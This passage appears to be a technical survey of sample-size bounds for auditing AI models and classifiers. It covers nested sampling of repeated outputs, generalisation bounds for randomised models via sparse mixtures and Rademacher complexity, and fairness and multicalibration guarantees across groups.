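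The auditor can still use the same outputs to get a valid interval for V(α) itself by moving the cut-off for flags. If the cut-off is α + Δ, the sandwich inequality shows that the expected share of flags is at most V(α) + η. If it is α − Δ, the expected share is at least V(α) − η. Suppose α = 0.15 and Δ = 0.05, and 8 per cent of inputs have observed rates above 0.20 and 11 per cent above 0.10. With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, V(0.15) is between 2 and 17 per cent. In the example with probabilities of 0.149 and 0.151, almost every observed rate would be between 0.10 and 0.20, so the interval would run from 0 to 100 per cent, which is valid but uninformative.

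Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, accept a similar widening when they train models. Each person faces many classification tasks, and nearly everyone's error rate, averaged over tasks, should be within α of a common value. Their algorithm guarantees 3α for the people and tasks in the training data, 5α for new people, 4α for new tasks and 6α when both are new. The sampled tasks are the same for everyone, unlike the outputs in a nested audit, so errors for different people are not independent. The number of tasks needs to grow only with a power of the logarithm of the number of people. In their experiment, with 200 neighbourhoods in place of people and 50 tasks, the theoretical guarantees were too loose to be informative, but performance on new data was much closer to training performance than the theory predicted.

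### The price compared with an average

At ε = δ = 0.05, estimating an average failure rate requires 738 outputs. The nested design requires 921 outputs on each of 738 inputs, about 680,000 in total, and its estimate is still subject to the margin Δ and the extra error η.

Much of this extra cost is unavoidable. Lee and Valiant (2019), in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty*, study a population of biased coins in which a fraction ρ, at most one half, land heads with probability at least 1/2 + Δ, and the rest with probability at most 1/2 − Δ. They prove that estimating ρ to within ε takes on the order of

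ρ·ln(1/δ)/(ε²Δ²)

flips, even if the choice of the next coin may depend on every earlier flip. If each coin always landed the same way, one flip per coin would be enough and the factor 1/Δ² would disappear. At Δ = 0.05 that factor is 400. It is smaller for limits well below one half, where results on a single input vary less.

The plain nested design needs an additional factor of about ln(1/ε), because it examines every coin closely enough to be nearly certain about it. When ρ is small, Lee and Valiant avoid most of this factor by stopping early on coins that look negative. They group a coin's flips into blocks of about 1/Δ² and take a majority vote in each block. They stop flipping the coin and record 0 as soon as heads no longer lead among the votes. This rejects some positive coins, so a coin that lasts to the final vote gets a value above 1 to compensate. With seven heads among eight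 votes, for example, heads stay ahead throughout in 6 of the 8 possible orders, so the coin gets 8/6 in those orders and the average over all orders is exactly 1. An auditor could use the same scheme when most inputs comply, with a vote on whether each block's failure rate exceeds α.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, tested such adaptive sampling on language models. They start with a prior distribution for each prompt's pass probability, update it after every output, and next run the prompt that should most reduce the uncertainty about how many of these probabilities exceed a threshold. This took 43 to 44 per cent fewer outputs than sampling every prompt equally on two agent benchmarks, and more than 50 per cent fewer on MT-Bench, a set of dialogue prompts. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it gave no real advantage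 at a threshold of 0.95, because the model refused nearly all of the requests almost every time. At thresholds of 0.8 or below, it took 54 to 84 per cent fewer outputs on that benchmark.

Their results also show that an average score can miss large differences between inputs. On GAIA, a benchmark of web-search questions, a single run passed 17 of 27 questions, but repeated runs suggested that only 6 had a pass probability above 0.9. On MT-Bench, two models each won about half the time on average, but repeated runs showed that one was preferred with probability above 0.75 on 23 of the 80 prompts and the other on about 20 different prompts. These counts apply only to the prompts in the benchmarks. A claim about new prompts would also need to include the ε from drawing inputs at random.

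### Dividing a budget between inputs and outputs

If the auditor requires a guarantee with a fixed margin, k depends mainly on Δ, and any extra budget should go mostly into more inputs. Suppose Δ = δ = 0.05 and η + ε may be at most 0.05. With η = 0.01, the auditor needs 921 outputs on each of 1,153 inputs, or 1.06 million outputs in total. The total is smallest at η ≈ 0.004, with about 1,104 outputs on each of 872 inputs, or 963,000 in total. It changes little near this minimum, so a rough choice of η is good enough.

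The split is different if the failure probabilities are spread smoothly rather than clustered at the limit. Banks have the same problem when they estimate how often a portfolio's expected loss will exceed a threshold. Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, describe the usual procedure, in which an outer step draws market conditions and an inner step re-prices each instrument under them. Their theorem, which Xu and Wang (2026) restate in *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation*, shows that under smoothness conditions the bias of V̂ shrinks like 1/k. Wrong flags below the limit largely cancel missed flags above it, whereas the sandwich inequality allows for all the errors going the same way.

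The theorem doesn't strictly cover pass/fail results, because they aren't continuous, but a simple example behaves the same way. If p(x) is uniform between 0 and 1, every number of failures from 0 to k is equally likely. At α = 0.15, the true violation rate is 85 per cent. With k = 20, the auditor flags inputs with four or more failures, an expected 17/21 (81.0 per cent) of all inputs. With k = 100, the expected share is 85/101 (84.2 per cent).

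If the bias is b/k and the variance is v/n, the expected squared error for a budget of B = nk outputs is b²/k² + vk/B. This is smallest at

k = (2b²B/v)^(1/3).

With a budget of B outputs, the number of outputs per input should therefore grow as B^(1/3) and the number of inputs as B^(2/3), as *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) also reports. In the uniform example, the best split of one million outputs is about 4,500 inputs with 220 outputs each, which gives a typical error of about 0.65 percentage points. One output from each of a million inputs would estimate the average failure rate to within about 0.05 points.

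Halving this design's error takes eight times as many outputs. Xu and Wang describe two improvements. Drawing more outputs for inputs near the limit, and fewer for those far from it, reduces the factor from 8 to about 5.7. Multilevel sampling first estimates the share of flagged inputs from many inputs with few outputs each. It then corrects the estimate by measuring how the flags change as k doubles, using fewer inputs at each doubling. *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation* (2018) combines the two ideas and reduces the factor to slightly more than 4, close to the factor for estimating an average. Xu and Wang's own refinement requires a numerical input variable with which the expected loss always increases. A portfolio model may have such a variable, but a set of prompts generally doesn't.

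When outputs are very scarce, the auditor can do better by fitting the whole distribution of p(x) than by flagging inputs one at a time. Tian and colleagues give the example of coins flipped twice each, where a quarter show two heads, half show one and a quarter show none. Half the observed rates are 0 or 1, but the data are possible only if nearly every coin is close to fair. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) proves that a maximum-likelihood fit achieves an error of order 1/k, the best possible, provided k grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs. Using the observed rates directly gives an error of about 1/√k. Both errors are averaged over all limits, so neither result guarantees accuracy at the particular α a regulator has set.

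### Violation rates for a whole class of tests

Now the auditor may choose any test t from a class T with VC dimension d after seeing the data. We treat each input and its k outputs as one observation. Each test gives each observation a flag, which is 1 if the test fails more than a share α of the k outputs. The observations are independent, so the ghost-sample proof applies to flags as it did to single verdicts.

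The proof needs a bound on the number of flag patterns on 2n observations. These contain 2nk input-output pairs, and two tests that agree on every pair produce the same flags. By Sauer's lemma there are therefore at most (2enk/d)ᵈ flag patterns. The VC inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of flags is within ε of its expected value for every test at once if

n ≥ (8/ε²)·[d·ln(2enk/d) + ln(4/δ)].

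The sandwich inequality is a statement about expected values and already holds for each test separately, so it needs no further correction. For every t in T,

V(t, α + Δ) − η − ε ≤ V̂(t) ≤ V(t, α − Δ) + η + ε.

The number of inputs n depends on the number of outputs per input, k, only through its logarithm. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, raising k from 1 to 921 increases n from about 408,000 to about 641,000, but the total number of outputs is then about 590 million. With the better constants of Leboeuf and colleagues, about 41,400 inputs and 38 million outputs are enough.

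The number of outputs per input doesn't depend on d, because the auditor never needs accurate estimates of p(t, x) for all tests on the same input. Estimating p(t, x) to within 0.05 for every test in a class with d = 10 would take about 26,000 outputs on a single input, by the same improved bound.

In *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, Sabato and Tishby (2011) use the same counting argument for problems in which a label belongs to a group of items. In drug design, for example, a molecule can take several shapes, and chemists can observe whether it binds to a target but not which shape did so. They show that the VC dimension of the rules for groups of up to k items is at most the larger of 16 and 2d·log₂(2ek), which is 245 for d = 10 and k = 921. They also prove that the logarithmic factor is necessary for some classes. Applied to flags at α = 0.15, their construction gives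 a class of tests with dimension at most 10 whose flags have dimension at least 90.

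## Bounds that hold for every randomised model at once

When a developer fits a model to the audit data, the guarantee has to cover every model the fitting could have produced. Training methods for fair classifiers search over mixtures of deterministic classifiers, so their guarantees have to cover every mixture.

Let H be the class of deterministic models, and fix one test. Write h(x) = 1 if model h fails the test on input x, and 0 if it passes. Let d be the VC dimension of this family of pass/fail rules. A mixture D over H fails on x with probability p_D(x), the total weight of the models with h(x) = 1. The developer knows the weights and can compute p_D(x) exactly without repeated runs. Bounding the failure rates of all mixtures at once is difficult because even two deterministic models have infinitely many mixtures.

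### Error rates carry over at no cost

The failure rate of a mixture is the weighted average of its members' failure rates, in the population and in the sample:

F(D) = Σ D(h)·F(h) and F̂(D) = Σ D(h)·F̂(h).

If |F̂(h) − F(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H, then

|F̂(D) − F(D)| ≤ Σ D(h)·|F̂(h) − F(h)| ≤ ε.

A sample large enough for the deterministic models is therefore large enough for all their mixtures. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, about 26,000 inputs are still enough. The same holds for any other quantity linear in the mixture weights, such as an approval rate or the difference between two groups' error rates.

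Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) rely on this fact in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*. Their method minimises the highest group error rate, then the second highest, and so on. For a guarantee that covers the ℓ highest error rates among K groups with tolerance α, the smallest group needs a sample of order ℓ²·(d·ln n + ln(K/δ))/α², whether or not the model is randomised.

A rule based on error rates can be unstable even when the rates are estimated accurately. Diana and colleagues give an example using a rule that minimises the highest group error rate, then the second-highest, and so on. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 50, 50 and 0 per cent on three groups, and another has 52, 0 and 50 per cent. The highest error rate can't be below 50 per cent, and only the first classifier achieves this. But if sampling error raises the estimate of this minimum to 51 per cent, the rule selects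 an equal mixture of the two, with error rates of 51, 25 and 25 per cent, because its second-highest rate is 25 per cent instead of 50. The lowest rate then rises from 0 to 25 per cent. Their definition of fairness therefore allows some slack at every stage.

### Violation rates do not carry over

The violation rate V(D, α) is the share of inputs with p_D(x) > α. It isn't an average of the members' violation rates, because the comparison with α comes after the averaging.

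Suppose the inputs are numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, each deterministic model fails on one interval (so d = 2), and α = 0.1. After seeing n sampled inputs, a developer could put weight 0.1 on the model that always fails and divide the other 0.9 equally among n models that fail only on tiny, disjoint intervals, one around each sampled input. Every sampled input then fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9/n, which is above the limit α. Inputs outside the tiny intervals fail with probability exactly 0.1, which is within the limit. The observed violation rate is therefore 100 per cent, although the true rate is close to zero.

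With other choices of intervals, the inputs above the limit can form any finite union of intervals. These sets have infinite VC dimension, so no sample size is enough for every mixture.

But for n = 1,000, the sampled inputs exceed the limit by only 0.0009, so a margin Δ rules out this example. The developer needs this margin even though p_D(x) is known exactly here, unlike in the nested design.

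Even with a margin, the VC dimension can be well above d = 2. With Δ = 0.05, a mixture can put weight 0.05 on the model that always fails and divide the remaining 0.95 equally among 18 disjoint intervals. Inputs in these intervals then fail with probability 0.103, and all others with probability 0.05. The mixtures can therefore pick out any union of 18 intervals, a family with VC dimension 36. The possible number of intervals grows in proportion to 1/Δ.

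### The sparse-mixture lemma

To use the union bound, we need to replace the infinitely many mixtures with a finite list. A sparse mixture gives equal weight to r deterministic models, possibly with repeats.

The lemma applies to any mixture D, any m inputs and any τ > 0. If r > ln(2m)/(2τ²), then some sparse mixture of r models from H has a failure probability within τ of p_D(x) at each of the m inputs.

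To prove this, we draw r models independently from D. On a given input x, each fails with probability p_D(x). By the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, the share that fails differs from p_D(x) by more than τ with probability at most 2·exp(−2rτ²). By the union bound, the probability of such a difference on at least one of the m inputs is at most 2m·exp(−2rτ²), which is less than 1. So there is at least one draw of r models whose share of failures is within τ of p_D(x) on all m inputs.

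For 2,000 inputs and τ = 0.05, a sparse mixture of 1,659 models is enough, however many models D combines. Like the ghost sample, the mixture is used only in the proof, so nobody has to find these models.

By Sauer's lemma, H produces at most (2en/d)ᵈ patterns on 2n inputs. The failure probabilities of a sparse mixture on these inputs depend only on the patterns of its r members, so there are at most

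(2en/d)^(dr)

different sparse mixtures to consider.

Now suppose that V(D, α + Δ) exceeds the observed rate V̂(D, α) by more than ε for some mixture D. With probability at least one half, the share of inputs above α + Δ in a ghost sample then exceeds V̂(D, α) by more than ε/2. Replace D with a sparse mixture that is within Δ/2 of it on all 2n inputs, and count inputs above α + Δ/2 in both samples. Every ghost input that was above α + Δ still counts, and no real input counts unless it was above α. The sparse mixture therefore has a gap of more than ε/2 at a single cut-off, and the coin-flip argument applies to it. The same reasoning covers observed rates that are too high. The result is that

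V(D, α + Δ) − ε ≤ V̂(D, α) ≤ V(D, α − Δ) + ε

for every mixture D at once, except with probability at most

4·(2en/d)^(dr)·exp(−nε²/8), where r is just above 2·ln(4n)/Δ².

The required sample size is of order d/(Δ²ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and ε = Δ = δ = 0.05, r is about 19,800 and n is about 14.5 billion. Two fairness papers first circulated in 2019 use sparse mixtures in similar arguments.

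### Excess unfairness over pairs of people

Jung and colleagues study pairs of people whom stakeholders want a classifier to treat in a certain order. Here h(x) = 1 means that classifier h approves person x. If a share w of the stakeholders say that x′ should do at least as well as x, the pair has excess unfairness

w·max(0, p_D(x) − p_D(x′) − α).

Alice and Bob's gap is 0.2 above the limit. If half the stakeholders want Bob to do at least as well as Alice, the pair's excess is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. U(D) is the average excess over random pairs from the population, and Û(D) is the average excess over all pairs in a sample of n people.

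The pairs overlap, so the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound doesn't apply directly to Û(D). McDiarmid's inequality applies instead. If a function of n independent draws changes by at most c when one draw changes, it differs from its mean by s or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2s²/(nc²)). Replacing one person affects n − 1 pairs, and only one order of each pair can have a positive excess, so Û(D) changes by at most 1/n. The bound is then 2·exp(−2ns²), the same as for an average of n independent results.

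The rest of the proof needs a finite list of mixtures. Because the excess includes a maximum with 0, it isn't linear in the weights of D, so Jung and colleagues use sparse mixtures. They conclude that a sample of order d/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, keeps Û(D) within ε of U(D) for every mixture at once. If stakeholders judge only a random selection of the pairs, the number of judged pairs must also be of order d/ε⁴, and the total error is at most 2ε.

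The proof in the October 2020 version of the paper has a mistake where it introduces the sparse mixture. Suppose D has a gap of more than ε/2 between the real and ghost samples, and the sparse mixture is within ε′ of D on every pair. Replacing D with the sparse mixture can move each of the two averages by ε′, so the mixture's gap is only guaranteed to exceed ε/2 − 2ε′. The paper gives ε/2 + ε′ instead. It then sets ε′ = ε/2, which makes the correct threshold −ε/2, so the argument proves nothing. The step from all pairs to the judged pairs contains the same sign error.

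The number of models in the theorem doesn't match the lemma either. With ε′ = ε/2, the lemma requires about 8·ln(2n²)/ε² models, but the theorem uses ln(2n²)/(8ε²), which is 64 times smaller.

Both mistakes are easy to repair. With ε′ = ε/8, the sparse mixture keeps a gap of more than ε/4. This choice also gives the smallest sample size, because n is proportional to 1/(ε′·(ε/2 − 2ε′))². If the sparse mixture changes each of the 2n approval probabilities by at most ε/16, it changes every difference between two of them by at most ε/8. By the sparse-mixture lemma, an r just above 128·ln(4n)/ε² is enough for this.

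The original proof then chooses n of the 2n people at random, without replacement, to be the real sample. These choices depend on one another, so the proof uses a version of McDiarmid's inequality for sampling without replacement. With the corrected threshold, this gives an exponent of nε²/512 instead of the printed nε²/32.

Swapping pairs by coin flips avoids the loss, because the coins are independent and each one changes the gap by at most 2/n. The ordinary form of McDiarmid's inequality then gives

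Pr[some D has |Û(D) − U(D)| > ε] ≤ 4·(2en/d)^(dr)·exp(−nε²/32).

The repaired formula has the same order, d/ε⁴, as the printed one, but its constants are much larger. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the printed formula gives a sample size of about 6.5 billion people and the repaired one about 5.8 trillion.

### Many tasks for each person

The theorem of Kearns and colleagues on average individual fairness concerns a violation rate. It gives the sample size behind their 5α guarantee for new people, when a separate mixture handles each of the m tasks. If everyone in the sample has an error rate, averaged over the tasks, within 3α of the common value γ, at most a share β of the population is further than 5α from γ, provided that n is of order

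m·d/(α²β²),

apart from logarithms and a small term for the confidence.

The proof replaces each of the m mixtures with a sparse mixture of r = ln(12nm/δ)/(2α²) models. This can change a sampled person's error rate by up to α, so everyone in the sample has an error rate within 4α of γ. There are at most about (2n)^(drm) combinations of sparse mixtures on the real and ghost samples, and a union bound over them shows that few people in the population have error rates more than 4α from γ.

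The proof must then return from the sparse mixtures to the original ones, for people outside the sample. The sparse-mixture lemma covers only a finite set of people, so Kearns and colleagues apply it to another imagined sample of n people, drawn independently of the mixtures. They conclude that the error rates under the original and sparse mixtures differ by more than α for only a small share of the population. This accounts for the step from 4α to 5α.

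The factor m makes n very large, because the guarantee for new tasks requires m to be of order 1/(ν⁴α⁴), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ν measures how close the algorithm gets to the lowest achievable error. At α = ν = 0.1, that is 100 million tasks, and n must be m times as large as for one task.

A different way of drawing the sparse mixture, which isn't in the paper, reduces the m·d in the sample size to roughly d + ln m. Each draw consists of choosing a task at random, then a model from that task's mixture, and recording whether the model errs on each person. The chance that a draw records an error for a person is exactly that person's average error rate, so about ln(4n)/(2α²) draws in total are enough for all 2n people, instead of that many for each task. Each draw has at most m·(2en/d)ᵈ possible error patterns, which gives the d + ln m.

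### A ramp in place of a step

Rothblum and Yona's *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018) starts from a distance that measures how similar two people are. It counts a pair as a violation if the classifier's probabilities for the two differ by more than that distance plus a small allowance. The proof replaces this yes-or-no count with a ramp function and uses Rademacher complexity instead of sparse mixtures. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random signs on average.

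For mixtures, the ramp is a function φ that is 0 up to α, rises linearly to 1 at α + Δ, and stays at 1. In both the population and the sample, the average of φ(p_D(x)) lies between the share of inputs with p_D(x) above α + Δ and the share with p_D(x) above α. Therefore, if the two averages differ by at most ε, then V(D, α + Δ) ≤ V̂(D, α) + ε. A ramp from α − Δ to α gives the other half of the inequality obtained from sparse mixtures.

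The bound on the difference between the averages uses the fact that mixtures over H have the same Rademacher complexity R as H. For any fixed signs, the linearity that made error rates carry over also makes a mixture's score the weighted average of its members' scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

The other fact is that applying a function with slope at most G multiplies the complexity by at most G. To see why, consider one input x and collect the terms for all other inputs in A. Averaging over the sign of x gives half the largest value of

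A(f) + A(g) + φ(f(x)) − φ(g(x)),

where f and g range over the class. The difference φ(f(x)) − φ(g(x)) is at most G·|f(x) − g(x)|. Swapping f and g doesn't change A(f) + A(g), so we can assume that f(x) ≥ g(x) and drop the absolute value. Replacing φ(f(x)) with G·f(x) therefore can't lower the average. Repeating this for every input proves the claim.

The ramp has slope 1/Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error for every mixture at once is therefore at most

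(2/Δ)·R + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where R ≤ √(d·ln(en/d)/(2n)).

Sauer's lemma and the exponential-moment argument for a single test give the bound on R. Dudley's chaining bounds R by a constant times √(d/n), so the required sample size is of order (d/Δ² + ln(1/δ))/ε². The ramp removes the logarithms other than ln(1/δ) but keeps the factor 1/Δ². The example with 18 intervals shows that a factor of order 1/Δ is unavoidable in general.

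Excess unfairness needs no ramp, because max(0, t − α) already has slope at most 1. Rothblum and Yona point out that this makes generalisation easier to prove. They match the people in the sample so that each belongs to only one pair, which makes the pairs independent. They also show that taking differences at most doubles the complexity. For mixtures over a class of dimension d, the number of pairs needed is then of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². This removes the extra factor 1/ε² from the theorem of Jung and colleagues, who describe their guarantee as somewhat tighter than Rothblum and Yona's. The rate follows directly from the ramp paper's method, though none of these papers states it for excess unfairness.

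The same method removes the factor m for many tasks, though this calculation isn't in the papers either. For fixed signs, the best mixture for one task doesn't depend on the mixtures for the others. The complexity of the average error rate is therefore at most the average of m complexities, each with the same bound as for one task. The sample size is then of order d/(α²β²), where the factor 1/α² remains because the quantity is still a violation rate.

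The table compares the two methods for d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, using Sauer's lemma for R.

| Quantity | Sparse mixtures | Rademacher complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess over pairs | 5.8 trillion people | 405,000 pairs (811,000 people) |
| Share of inputs above the limit, Δ = 0.05 | 14.5 billion inputs | 53 million inputs |

A bound on the average excess also limits the share of violations. If the average excess is 0.005 and every stakeholder supports every constraint, at most 10 per cent of pairs can exceed the limit by more than 0.05, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.005. But to estimate a share to within ε this way, the developer must know the average excess to within εΔ, so the factor 1/Δ² returns.

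Rothblum and Yona use a similar argument to derive a bound on individuals from the share of violating pairs. If 1 per cent of pairs are violations, at most 10 per cent of people can be in violation with more than 10 per cent of the population. The guarantee doesn't protect any particular person, and a small group could bear all the unfairness. They also show why a developer might have to accept this weaker guarantee. In one construction, everyone has a hidden counterpart who should get a different decision but whom the similarity measure treats as identical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this measure from one that imposes no constraints. An efficient learner that must avoid every violation therefore does little better than guessing, even when a perfectly accurate and fair classifier exists.

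### People who flag unfair pairs

Jung and colleagues tried their method with 43 undergraduates and the records of 5,829 criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said whether a model that predicts reoffending should treat the two equally. The records gave each defendant's sex, age, race, criminal history and charge, but not whether the person had reoffended. The students asked for equal treatment in 1,432 of the 2,150 pairs.

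The researchers then trained a randomised model for each student, limiting the difference in predicted probability for every pair the student flagged. Without constraints, the error rate was about 32 per cent. For some students, a small increase in error removed much of the unfairness. For others, the model did no better than a mixture of the most accurate classifier and random guessing. Students who flagged more pairs tended to get less accurate models, with a correlation of about 0.69 when the limit was 0.3. But among students who flagged about 16 pairs, error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points.

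These results describe only the pairs on which the researchers trained the models, and the students were not people affected by such predictions. For a model chosen without looking at the answers, 50 independent pairs would be enough to estimate one student's average excess to within 19 percentage points at δ = 0.05, and all 2,150 would be enough to estimate the average over the 43 students to within 3 points. For mixtures trained on the same answers, over a class with d = 10, the Rademacher bound with 2,150 pairs guarantees an estimate only to within 52 points.

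To reduce this to five points, the panel would have to judge about 405,000 pairs, which would take roughly 8,100 people judging 50 pairs each. If the developer instead froze the model and asked for judgements on new pairs, 738 pairs would be enough, and 15 people could judge them.

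## Failure rates within groups and calibration tests

A sample of 21,940 outputs can cover a million groups at once, but it estimates only the share of the whole population that both belongs to a group and fails the test. People in the group usually want to know how often the model fails for people like them. Let s(g) be the share of the population in group g, and let J(g) be the share that is in the group and fails test t. The failure rate within the group is

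F(t | g) = J(g)/s(g).

For a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, J(g) is at most 0.01. An estimate of zero is therefore within two percentage points of J(g), even if the model fails for every member of the group.

### Small groups leave few observations

A group that makes up 1% of the population has about 100 members in a sample of 10,000 people. At δ = 0.05, the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound puts the estimate of the group's failure rate within √(ln 40/200) ≈ 0.14 of the true rate, compared with 0.014 for the whole population. Estimating the group's rate to within 0.05 requires 738 members, so the auditor must sample about 73,800 people or recruit members directly.

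Estimating J(g) and s(g) separately and dividing them appears to require a much larger sample. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (Shabat, Cohen and Mansour, 2020) proves that the ratio is within ε of the truth if the denominator is at least ψ and both estimates are within ψε/3 of their true values. For ψ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, each estimate must be accurate to one sixtieth of a percentage point, and the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound then requires about 79 million people. The bound requires so many because it allows for events that happen half the time, while only 1 per cent of people belong to this group. It is better to count the members first, because once we know which people in the sample are members, their results are independent draws with mean F(t | g).

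For a list of N groups fixed in advance, the union bound then gives each group its own accuracy,

√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n_g)),

where n_g is the number of members in the sample. With 1,000 groups and 10,000 people, this is 3.3 points for a group with 5,000 members and 23 points for one with 100.

No sample size gives the same accuracy for every group in an infinite family. If the groups are age ranges, for example, some range is so narrow that it contains only one person from the sample, for whom the model failed. The observed failure rate in that range is 100 per cent, whatever the true rate. A guarantee for the whole family must either give small groups less weight or leave them out.

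### Weighting the disparity by group size

Kearns and colleagues give small groups less weight. Let A be the model's overall approval rate and A(g) its approval rate within group g. The model satisfies their version of statistical parity if every group g in the class G has

s(g)·|A − A(g)| ≤ γ.

A second definition compares false positive rates, the rates at which the model predicts yes for people whose true outcome is no. In this definition, s(g) is the share of the population that is in the group and has a true outcome of no.

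"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" uses a classifier that approves only black men and white women to show why an audit needs many groups. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, the classifier approves half of all men, half of all women, half of all black people and half of all white people, but it rejects every black woman. Black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 percentage points below average, so the weighted disparity is 0.125.

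The weighting permits large gaps in small groups. With γ = 0.005, the approval rate may differ from the average by up to one percentage point in a group that is half the population, five points in a group of 10 per cent, and 50 points in a group of 1 per cent. A group and its complement always have the same weighted disparity, because their gaps, weighted by size, sum to zero. A group of 99 per cent therefore meets the limit exactly when the remaining 1 per cent does.

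In return, the auditor does not have to divide by a small number. The weighted disparity equals |s(g)·A − J(g)|, where J(g) is now the share of the population that is in the group and gets approved. The auditor can estimate s(g), A and J(g) by averages over the whole sample. If each estimate is within ε of its true value, the estimated disparity is within 3ε of the true disparity.

When a developer fits the classifier to the same data, the estimate of J(g) must be accurate for every classifier h in a class H and every group g in G. Each test checks whether h gives a positive prediction and the person is in g, so the growth functions of H and G multiply and their logarithms add. Kearns and colleagues conclude that a sample of order (d_H + d_G)/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate all the weighted disparities to within ε, where d_H and d_G are the VC dimensions of H and G.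 If both are 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the improved ghost-sample bound requires about 54,000 people for J(g). For a frozen classifier, only the groups vary, and about 26,000 people are enough.

The result extends unchanged to randomised classifiers, as it does for error rates, because a mixture's value of s(g)·(A − A(g)) is the average of its members' values.

Averaging also means that unfair classifiers can form a fair mixture. Suppose one classifier approves all men and no women, and another does the reverse. Each has a weighted disparity of 0.25, but an equal mixture has none. The mixture is fair only if the lender draws a classifier anew for each applicant. A lender who draws one classifier and applies it to everyone will reject all the men or all the women.

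Kearns and colleagues tested their training method on the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes about 2,000 US communities. The groups were all those that a linear rule on 18 protected attributes can define, so d_G = 19. The trained models' error rates ranged from about 21 per cent, with no measured unfairness, to about 12 per cent, with a weighted disparity of 0.025. After proving their sample-size theorems, the researchers treat the data as the whole population, so these figures describe the records themselves. The improved bound requires about 217,000 records to estimate J(g) to within 0.025 for all these groups, even for a frozen classifier.

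### Calibration within groups

Suppose a hospital uses a risk score to decide which patients get a follow-up visit. The score is calibrated if about 30 per cent of patients with a score of 0.3 have the adverse event, and likewise for every other score. If half of all patients have the event, a score of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the hospital choose between patients. A calibrated score can also be too high for older patients and too low for younger ones, if the errors cancel overall. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a chosen family.

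Splitting each group by score makes the samples smaller still. Shabat and colleagues deal with this by setting minimum sizes. Their guarantee covers a group only if it makes up at least a share γ of the population, and it covers a score level within that group only if at least a share ψ of the members receive it. Take N groups, a finite class H of predictors and score levels of width λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the observed calibration errors that meet the minimum sizes are within ε of the true ones if

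n ≥ (8/(ε²γψ))·ln(8N|H|/(δλ)).

For one frozen predictor, 100 groups, ten score levels, γ = ψ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the required sample is about 3.8 million people. Choosing among a million predictors raises it only to 8.3 million. Much of the 3.8 million comes from loose constants. There are 1,000 combinations of group and score level, and 2,119 people in each are enough by the formula for a finite list. The smallest combination that counts contains 1 per cent of the population, so a sample of about 212,000 would include 2,119 people from it on average.

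The factor 1/(γψ) is unavoidable because a given combination may contain only a share γψ of the sample. Shabat and colleagues prove a lower bound on the sample size of order ln(1/δ)/(γψε²).

For infinite classes of predictors, the graph dimension replaces ln|H|. It is the size of the largest set of people who can be assigned scores so that, for every subset, some predictor in the class gives the assigned scores to exactly the people in that subset. The rules "the predictor gives score v" have VC dimension at most the graph dimension, and so do the rules "the predictor gives score v and the event happens". Dividing the rate at which the second rule holds by the rate at which the first holds gives the observed event rate at score v. Because the proof relies on the lemma about ratios, the sample size grows with 1/ψ² instead of 1/ψ. The paper left infinite families of groups as an open problem.

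### Auditing and learning with infinitely many groups

Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, covers infinite families by weighting instead of setting minimum sizes. Let g(x) be +1 for people in the group and −1 for everyone else. The multicalibration error of a predictor p is the largest value, over all groups g in the family, of

Σ |E[g(x)·1{p(x) = v}·(v − y)]|,

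where the sum runs over the scores v and 1{p(x) = v} is 1 for people with that score and 0 for others. Scores that few people receive contribute little to the sum.

For a given predictor with m different scores and a family of groups with VC dimension d, a sample of order (d + m)/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate this error to within ε. The m comes from a union bound over choices of sign. A sum of m absolute values equals the largest sum obtainable by giving each term a plus or minus sign, and the 2ᵐ ways to choose the signs add m·ln 2 to the logarithm in the bound. Okoroafor also proves that at least order √d/ε² samples are necessary, which leaves a gap in the dependence on d. Computing the estimate can be intractable even with enough data.

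A predictor can have a small error by this measure even if, at each score, its predictions are far off for some group. Okoroafor gives an example with m scores in which half the people at each score have a true rate 0.25 above it and half have a rate 0.25 below it. With any one group in the family, the auditor can detect the problem at only one score, so with ten scores the multicalibration error is 0.025. If the auditor may choose a different group at each score, as in "swap" multicalibration, the error is 0.25. Estimating the swap error takes a sample of order md/ε², because the auditor makes m separate choices of group.

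Learning a multicalibrated predictor is a different problem from auditing one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that calibration alone takes only order 1/ε² samples, since a developer can estimate the average outcome and predict it for everyone. For calibration within groups, earlier algorithms needed order 1/ε⁷ or 1/ε⁴ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper established that 1/ε³ is the right order for finite families of groups, but its algorithm goes through the groups one by one, which is impossible when there are too many to list.

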